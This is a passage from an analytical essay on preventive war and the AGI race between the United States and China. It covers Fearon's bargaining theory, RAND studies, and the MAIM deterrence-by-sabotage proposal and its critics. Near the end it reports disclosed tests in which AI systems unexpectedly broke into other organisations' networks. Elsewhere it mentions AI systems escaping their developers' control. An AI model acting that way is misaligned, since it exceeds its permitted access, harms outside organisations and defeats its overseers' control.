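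Concessions can also shift power when the thing in dispute is a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. According to Powell, Fearon later showed that such bargaining need not end in war if each small concession changes the military odds only slightly. The danger arises when one more concession makes the odds jump, for example by handing over a mountain pass. In Powell's version, where war stays costly even for patient states, the jump has to be large to cause war.

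### When a state can choose whether to arm

These models mostly treat a shift in power as something neither side chooses, as when one economy outgrows another. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts come from a decision to invest in military power. A government won't start a military programme if it expects its rival to see the programme and fight rather than let it succeed, because war would come before any benefit. In their model, peace prevails whenever the rival can observe the decision perfectly.

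Preventive war then requires uncertainty. A government that can hide its programme may hope to finish a weapon before its rival finds out. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence, so it may attack a state that has built nothing. Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme in 2003, but it had not convinced the US government of that.

The peaceful half of this argument fits nuclear weapons better than AI. A country can give up the bomb and still have a modern economy. Companies build advanced AI largely to sell it, so a government that stopped them to reassure a rival would give up large economic benefits as well as a weapon. It would take a stronger threat of attack to make a government accept that loss.

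### The historical record

Some historians have thought preventive motives almost universal. Fearon quotes A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. E. H. Carr thought that states fight the most serious wars to become stronger or, more often, to stop another country from becoming stronger. Lindley's estimate of 29% is much lower, even though it includes preemptive wars. Part of the difference comes from what each writer counts, since a war may involve a preventive motive that could not have caused it alone. Fearon thinks this was true of Germany's fear of Russia in 1914. The fear made Germany more willing to risk war, because Germany could not have relied on a Russian promise to behave moderately in the Balkans once Russia was stronger. But he doesn't think it produced the war by itself, because Berlin seems to have hoped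 at first that Russia would back down.

Counts of wars also leave out shifts in power that ended peacefully, so they cannot show how dangerous a typical shift is. Levy noted that scholars have paid less attention to sudden shifts caused by new technology than to gradual ones caused by economic growth. This second gap matters more for AI. Nuclear programmes are the closest historical comparison.

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb, and in July 1963 he had his envoy Averell Harriman ask the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about ways to limit or prevent it. Khrushchev showed no interest. The following year Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a Chinese bomb would do little to change the military balance and that a strike would probably only buy time. In September 1964 President Lyndon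 Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, and China tested its bomb a month later. In the model's terms, Washington concluded that p2 would be close to p1. The United States kept its overwhelming nuclear superiority for years afterwards.

Israel and the United States made the opposite choice about Iran. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and American bombers struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan nine days later. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran could produce a weapon within a year, perhaps within months. The American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress in March that her agencies did not believe Iran was building one. Even by Netanyahu's account, the motive was preventive, because the danger he described was a weapon Iran might soon have.

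Officials disagreed about how long the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear programme. In an early assessment that leaked, the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated a few months, while the Pentagon's spokesman said in July that the delay was closer to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. Iran then suspended cooperation with his inspectors, so outsiders knew less about its remaining uranium than before the attacks. By March 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again, and Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

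The simple model cannot capture this kind of result because it assumes that a war permanently settles the dispute. Suppose a raid only delays a fall in the attacker's strength from 0.6 to 0.4 by two periods. If the attacker's share of the stake roughly follows its strength, it gains 0.2 in each period, or 0.38 in total after discounting. The raid is worthwhile only if its full cost, including retaliation, is below 0.38. A raid that drives the programme underground may also create the uncertainty that Debs and Monteiro identify as the cause of preventive war, and so lead to another raid.

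### Would states fight over AGI?

The argument for racing to build superintelligence implies a risk of preventive war. People who favour a race usually expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals. If rival governments expect the same, the one behind has a reason to attack before the race ends. Someone who doubts that the advantage would be so large has less reason to worry about war, but also less reason to race.

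*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines this danger through four main variables, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes in *Import AI 430* (2025). The first is the nature of the expected shift in power, which corresponds to the fall from p1 to p2. The second is how well different preventive strategies would work, since an attack may fail or only cause a delay, as Iran illustrates. The third is what those strategies would cost, which corresponds to c. The fourth is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, which concerns how bad the later peace would be, including the possibility that the stronger rival would make extreme demands.

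After working through several scenarios, the two researchers conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Before anyone has AGI, a government considering an attack has to risk a major war over a technology whose effects it can only guess at. A state that already has AGI has less to fear than one without it, but it knows much more about what it would lose if a rival caught up, and AGI might also improve its chances in a war. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* describes how uncertainty could strengthen the pressure to act as well as discourage leaders from taking great risks.

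The risk of attack therefore depends heavily on what leaders believe. According to the RAND study, an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect change to be fast and the first country to develop AGI to stay ahead. Clark warns that people who advise governments could make leaders more willing to attack by convincing them that AI will transform the world. Saying nothing would not help much, because leaders will form beliefs about AI anyway, and Rendall and colleagues' warning about unfounded fears applies to prevention as much as to preemption.

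A RAND game offers some evidence about how such beliefs affect decisions. In the game, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants discussed an AI crisis with a simulated national security adviser. Those who expected the first country to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. This is consistent with the theory, although the participants did not face real retaliation.

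Nuclear weapons are the main reason to expect restraint. If Fearon's doubts about disarming strikes (in the volume by Kreps and colleagues) are justified, a country that falls behind in AI can still deter conquest, so p2 falls less than people who expect total domination assume. The losses from a full-scale war between the United States and China would also be far above the level at which the model rules out any attack. The exception for subjugation still applies, because a government convinced that its rival's AI would soon neutralise its nuclear forces and end its independence might think it had little to lose by attacking.

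A limited strike would be much less destructive than a war, at least if the other side believed it was limited and did not escalate. One published American proposal is that Washington consider military strikes on Chinese data centres if China came close to reaching AGI first. The attacker would need to know which buildings mattered, and it would have to expect that copies of the software and the people who wrote it would survive. In Iran, damage to large and unusual industrial plants caused an uncertain delay. AI developers can rent computing power elsewhere, though a project that needs one enormous data centre would be more vulnerable.

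A state could also turn to covert sabotage. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China as a game and finds that both sides sabotage each other when they play only once. A single round leaves out later retaliation and agreements, so it probably overstates the appeal of sabotage in a long rivalry.

The RAND study recommends making AI infrastructure harder to attack by spreading it across several protected sites with spare capacity. A rival that expects a strike to fail has less reason to launch one. But the same measures can make a project harder to observe. They also weaken the threat of attack, which keeps states from arming in Debs and Monteiro's model. Dispersal is safest when rivals can still see roughly what the project is doing.

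### Can a leading state reassure its rivals?

A promise not to exploit AGI has the problem Fearon describes, because the leader could break it as soon as it had the power to do so. Fearon suggests that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by instead limiting its new strength or transferring some of it to the rival. Great powers in earlier centuries did something similar when they allowed each other territorial "compensation" after one of them made a gain. For AI, the equivalent might be sharing access to advanced systems or the chips that run them. This reduces the shift in power itself, so it doesn't depend on trust. But it is a lot to ask of a government that has spent heavily to get ahead, and sharing dangerous systems has its own risks.

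*Hedging for Better Bets* is more optimistic about signals. In its model, the declining state is unsure whether the rising one has hostile aims, and it responds with limited containment short of war. Containment reduces what a hostile state gains by pretending to be friendly, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. This can be enough to prevent war even when the shift in power is large. Fearon's pessimistic conclusion still applies if the declining state already knows that the two sides' goals conflict. Powell thinks something like this happened in 1939, when Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

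Rivals can also misread signals. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door crisis simulation with American and Chinese teams that he helped to organise. The Americans thought they were showing restraint, but the Chinese team concluded that the Americans were preparing to fight. A pause in AI development could cause the same confusion, since a laboratory that stops announcing new models might have slowed down or started working in secret. A leading state would do better to offer something its rivals can check, such as inspections of its largest data centres, than to rely on them to interpret its silence correctly.

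## Deterrence by sabotage: the 2025 MAIM proposal

A leading state might refuse inspections, or its rivals might not trust what the inspectors found. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals in this position would sabotage the leader's AI projects rather than let it pull too far ahead. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD), which depends on each side's second-strike capability. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

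Their argument runs as follows:

1. If one state alone had superintelligence, its rivals' survival would be in danger. A state that kept control of the system could use it to build overwhelming weapons. If it lost control, the system itself would threaten everyone.
2. Projects to build superintelligence are easy to sabotage. They need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large data centres, and most developers have weak security.
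3. A state that fears for its survival and is able to disable a rival's project will do so.
4. Governments can foresee this, so none of them makes a bid for dominance.

The possibility of losing control of the system makes this different from the usual case for preventive war. Even a credible promise to use the system peacefully would not reassure a government that expected it to escape.

The argument also depends on a large gap opening between the leader and everyone else. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that it will, because progress had been fairly steady, China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote, and it could probably steal an American model. In *Superpowers and AGI*, a report for the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes points out that a state with AGI would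 still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a lead of a few months could grow enormously during an "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research done entirely by AI systems. That possibility alone could frighten a government, but the government would need to be fairly sure of it before risking a war.

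Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage to escalate gradually. A state would start with espionage, go on to covert interference and open cyberattacks, and strike data centres only if those failed. Beyond that, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting with milder measures gives the developer a chance to stop.

### A forecast and a policy

MAIM is both a forecast and a policy. The forecast is that mutual sabotage is the default, because states already have the motive and the means. The policy is meant to make that standoff safer. Governments would tell each other which projects they could not tolerate, agree on an order of escalation, avoid fortifying their own projects against attack, and let others verify what they were building. Someone could accept the forecast but think the policy would be a disaster, or like the policy but doubt that governments would follow it.

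Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, assigns probabilities to the forecast, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He thinks there is a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that the sabotage succeeds and the United States backs down. These numbers are one researcher's guesses. They also imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that the sabotage succeeds and the United States does not back down.

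*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats the threat of sabotage as a possible default, but one that would be stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and do enough damage to it. So far, governments have shown few signs of thinking in these terms. Mazarr finds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that American officials believe they are ahead and can stay there. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

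Neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to have announced a policy on sabotaging foreign AI projects, although a government planning covert sabotage would be unlikely to announce it. Think tanks have discussed the idea more openly. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes's view that cyberattacks on AGI projects "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and reports that he wants the United States to prepare for possible strikes on Chinese data centres. According to the French technology site Developpez.com, Stokes also calls such strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. The Chinese news portal China.com (2026) ran the story with the words "extremely reckless" in the headline.

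### Why the sabotage would be preventive

Hendrycks and colleagues correctly use the term "preventive sabotage" in defining MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, use the term "AI preemption" and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which was also preventive. They argue that states would see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat. But during development, only the system's completion would be imminent, not an attack.

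Levy's definition of preventive war covers only military responses to a shift in power, so it includes a missile strike on a data centre but not covert sabotage or cyberattacks. A state that escalated through all of MAIM's threats would therefore end up waging preventive war. A strike meant to stop a rival from losing control of its AI is harder to classify. It would be more like bombing a neighbour's unsafe nuclear reactor, because the rival would not be gaining power and would itself be a victim if it lost control.

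MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in that a state may be attacked for building advanced AI, whereas under MAD it may build weapons and suffers retaliation only if it uses them. Mazarr thinks this reverses the logic of MAD, since nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to disarm the other. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including an unmistakable trigger, clear attribution and a retaliatory force that survives attack, and find most of them missing or doubtful in MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not rely on retaliation, so some of these features are irrelevant. They are right that MAIM does not need a retaliatory force that survives attack, but a state that plans to disable a project still has to find it, decide when it has become intolerable, and do enough damage.

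### Walzer's test and the training run

A training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, would rarely meet Walzer's test of sufficient threat. The test first requires a manifest intent to injure. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance is itself coercive, which makes sabotage a form of self-defence. Their argument would be persuasive if a government had declared such a bid, or was developing the system under military command for use against a particular rival. But most developers of advanced AI are commercial companies, and a training run looks much the same whether the model will be used to write software or design weapons. This similarity also makes it difficult to call the run active preparation for an attack.

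Walzer's remaining requirement, that waiting greatly increases the risk, is easier to meet. If an intelligence recursion could turn a small lead into dominance within months, a state that waited might lose its last chance to act. But a state that struck only because delay was dangerous would be acting on fear of another's power, which Walzer rejected as a reason for war. If Stokes is right that AGI takes time to turn into military strength, rivals could wait for threats or weapons programmes that revealed hostile intent.

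The test fits even less well when the fear is loss of control, since a reckless developer does not intend to injure anyone. Someone might defend a strike as the only way to avert a disaster, but they would need strong evidence that this particular system would escape.

The method of attack matters too. A missile would kill technicians and guards, and Walzer's objection to killing soldiers who have done nothing wrong applies even more strongly to civilians. Corrupting a training run might hurt nobody, but Walzer's exception for force short of war would probably not cover it. Neither the United States nor China is clearly the kind of brutal aggressor he had in mind, and sabotage between them could lead to a full war.

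An agreed limit would change part of the answer, because Walzer exempts ordinary arms-race preparations only while they respect such limits. If both governments had agreed not to let AI systems run AI research unsupervised, a secret project to do so would be evidence of bad faith and perhaps of preparation for something worse, but it would not prove an intent to injure. A red line announced by one government alone would matter much less, because a state cannot make its rival's ordinary conduct aggressive just by objecting to it. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China.

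### Can a rival see enough, and where is the line?

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states cannot observe each other's progress as reliably as MAIM requires. They can see the data centres, since it would be hard to hide much construction on the current scale. In *The Compute Coalition* (2026), Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy expect the largest American technology companies to spend some $670 billion on computing clusters this year, about two-thirds of a worldwide total of almost $1 trillion. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the biggest data centres give off too much heat to be easily built underground. But a satellite photograph doesn't show whether the computers inside are serving customers or designing the next AI model. Even people with inside information may misjudge what a new system can do. In the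 RAND crisis game, Predd and colleagues found that participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect spies to supply much of the information that satellites cannot, because security at most AI companies is poor. They also think the threat of sabotage would push states to accept inspections. In *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), David Abecassis argues that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but it is supposed to get them by making that threat. Without inspections, it would have to threaten things it can already see, such as harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, and the rival would have good reason to resist that as blackmail.

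Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is fair, but intelligence errors are more dangerous under a policy of acting on the intelligence. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report about an American military analyst who used a language model to write an intelligence report in spring 2026. The analyst's report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept it. A training run is much harder to check than a ship. Schelling's warning-system problem applies because a government determined not to miss a real bid for dominance will have to tolerate more false alarms.

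Even with better intelligence, a state would still have to decide what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the red line at intelligence recursion, where a large fleet of AI systems designs their successors without human help. Abecassis objects that this is about as late as a state could react. Companies also automate research gradually, so they may never take one step that clearly crosses the line. A model built mainly to write software will often be better at AI research too, so it is hard to forbid one kind of progress while permitting the other.

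Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, and that deterrence can work without an exact line. They note that no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though Washington has never said precisely what would provoke a nuclear response. The comparison only partly supports their argument, because the automation of research is a matter of degree, while a blackout is sudden and obvious to everyone.

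MAIM's proponents suggest that early, limited sabotage could serve as a warning to a developer that it had crossed a line. Yet they also say that MAIM works even if nobody can identify the saboteur. A company that mistakes sabotage for a software fault learns nothing about a foreign government's limits, so sabotage meant as a warning has to be recognisable as sabotage, which removes much of the protection of secrecy.

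Abecassis would move the line much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Governments could monitor both more easily and would have more time to respond, but the earlier line would also delay many useful applications of AI.

### Is delay enough?

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could stop a determined state. Developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games that Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects covertly, and both carry on at a slower pace.

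Sabotage may fail to deter a project even when it would probably stop it. Suppose a government values superintelligence at 100 and a project costs 5. If sabotage has an 80% chance of stopping the project, the expected gain is still 15, so the government goes ahead. Sabotage would need to work more than 95% of the time to make the expected gain negative. If successful sabotage also came with wider attacks that did another 50 in damage, that threshold would fall to about 63%. Abecassis similarly concludes that deterrence by denial, which threatens to make the project fail, probably isn't strong enough, and that states would be drawn towards deterrence by punishment, which threatens other things their rivals value and is more likely to escalate.

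Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, that a government that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a government that carries on. Threats tied to the riskiest methods would steer it towards safer ones, and having to protect its projects would slow it down. They also think powerful states could cut off the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

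Whether a delay matters depends on the size of the lead. If the leader loses six months, a rival that was six months behind could catch up, which might be enough to prevent dominance. If both sides lose six months, the gap stays the same. Both would have more time to make AI safe, but they would probably trust each other less.

### Threatening a nuclear power

The measures that would do the most damage are the hardest to threaten credibly. The threat of a cyberattack is credible because states already carry out many, but an attack may only delay an AI project. Missile strikes on American or Chinese territory could do more damage but would risk nuclear war. Rehman and colleagues argue that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that even a cyberattack might be dangerous, because the 2018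 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging one. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments understand the stakes, and point out that MAD would have seemed absurd in 1930. A state could also show its resolve by escalating gradually. Delaney finds this partly convincing, but notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without doing much to follow through. Gradual escalation also gives the other side time to protect its projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers became able to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on missile threats alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

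### Could the policy cause the war it is meant to deter?

Rehman and colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other for signs of a breakthrough and is ready to attack on ambiguous evidence. Mazarr, who quotes the phrase, adds that a state able to finish superintelligence before its rivals strike could then stop them from striking. MAIM could therefore reward the speed and secrecy it is supposed to discourage.

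Hendrycks and Khoja say that these critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence itself. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might turn to preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Clear limits and graduated measures would give it other options. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that the race would be peaceful without MAIM, but it is less convincing about the parts of the policy that could add new dangers.

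One of these is the advice not to fortify AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state which fortifies its projects and refuses inspections confirms its belligerent intentions. But a government that only feared sabotage would fortify its projects too, so fortification is ambiguous evidence of intent. Weak security also makes it easier for criminals and terrorists to steal dangerous models, and keeping AI away from terrorists is another aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*.

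Accidents could be mistaken for attacks as well. Biddle notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed tests in which their AI systems unexpectedly broke into other organisations' networks. If an American system broke into a Chinese laboratory's network while both governments were expecting sabotage, Beijing might not believe it was an accident.

Delaney argues that the choice depends on how one ranks three outcomes: a war that turns nuclear, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race to superintelligence without Chinese interference. Someone who thinks developers will almost certainly lose control of superintelligence unless they slow down may accept a considerable risk of war, but there is much less reason to accept that risk if the control problem seems manageable.

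### Two alternatives from RAND

Mazarr and Mueller, two of the three RAND critics, have since helped develop alternatives. Under Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also follow foreign progress closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and protect its AI infrastructure and wider society against attacks, misuse and loss of control. Mazarr hopes to recreate the condition that kept the nuclear peace, in which an attacker could not expect to escape retaliation.

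Mazarr's plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so no single moment will offer total dominance. If he is right, states have little reason to strike. If change is sudden, a promise not to attack would be hard to keep, because the state that fell behind would have to honour it just when it was most afraid. The plan's aims also conflict, because Mazarr wants good intelligence about foreign AI projects but would hide and disperse American ones, which would leave Beijing unsure of American progress.

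In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to make American AI infrastructure more resilient, and they would add defences against new military capabilities that a rival might develop with AI. They aim to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, rather than to win it or slow it down. Their strategy depends less on trust than Mazarr's mutual promise does, because the United States could begin alone. It would also reduce the shift in power that a preventive attacker fears, because a country that can withstand a rival's AI-enabled weapons has less to lose if the rival gets AGI first. However, the defences would have to keep pace with weapons that nobody has seen yet, and a rival might suspect that they were meant to protect the United States during an American attack.

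Neither alternative would do much to stop a foreign project that was about to lose control of its AI. MAIM is at least designed for that case, although a state would have to recognise the danger in time and do more than delay the project.
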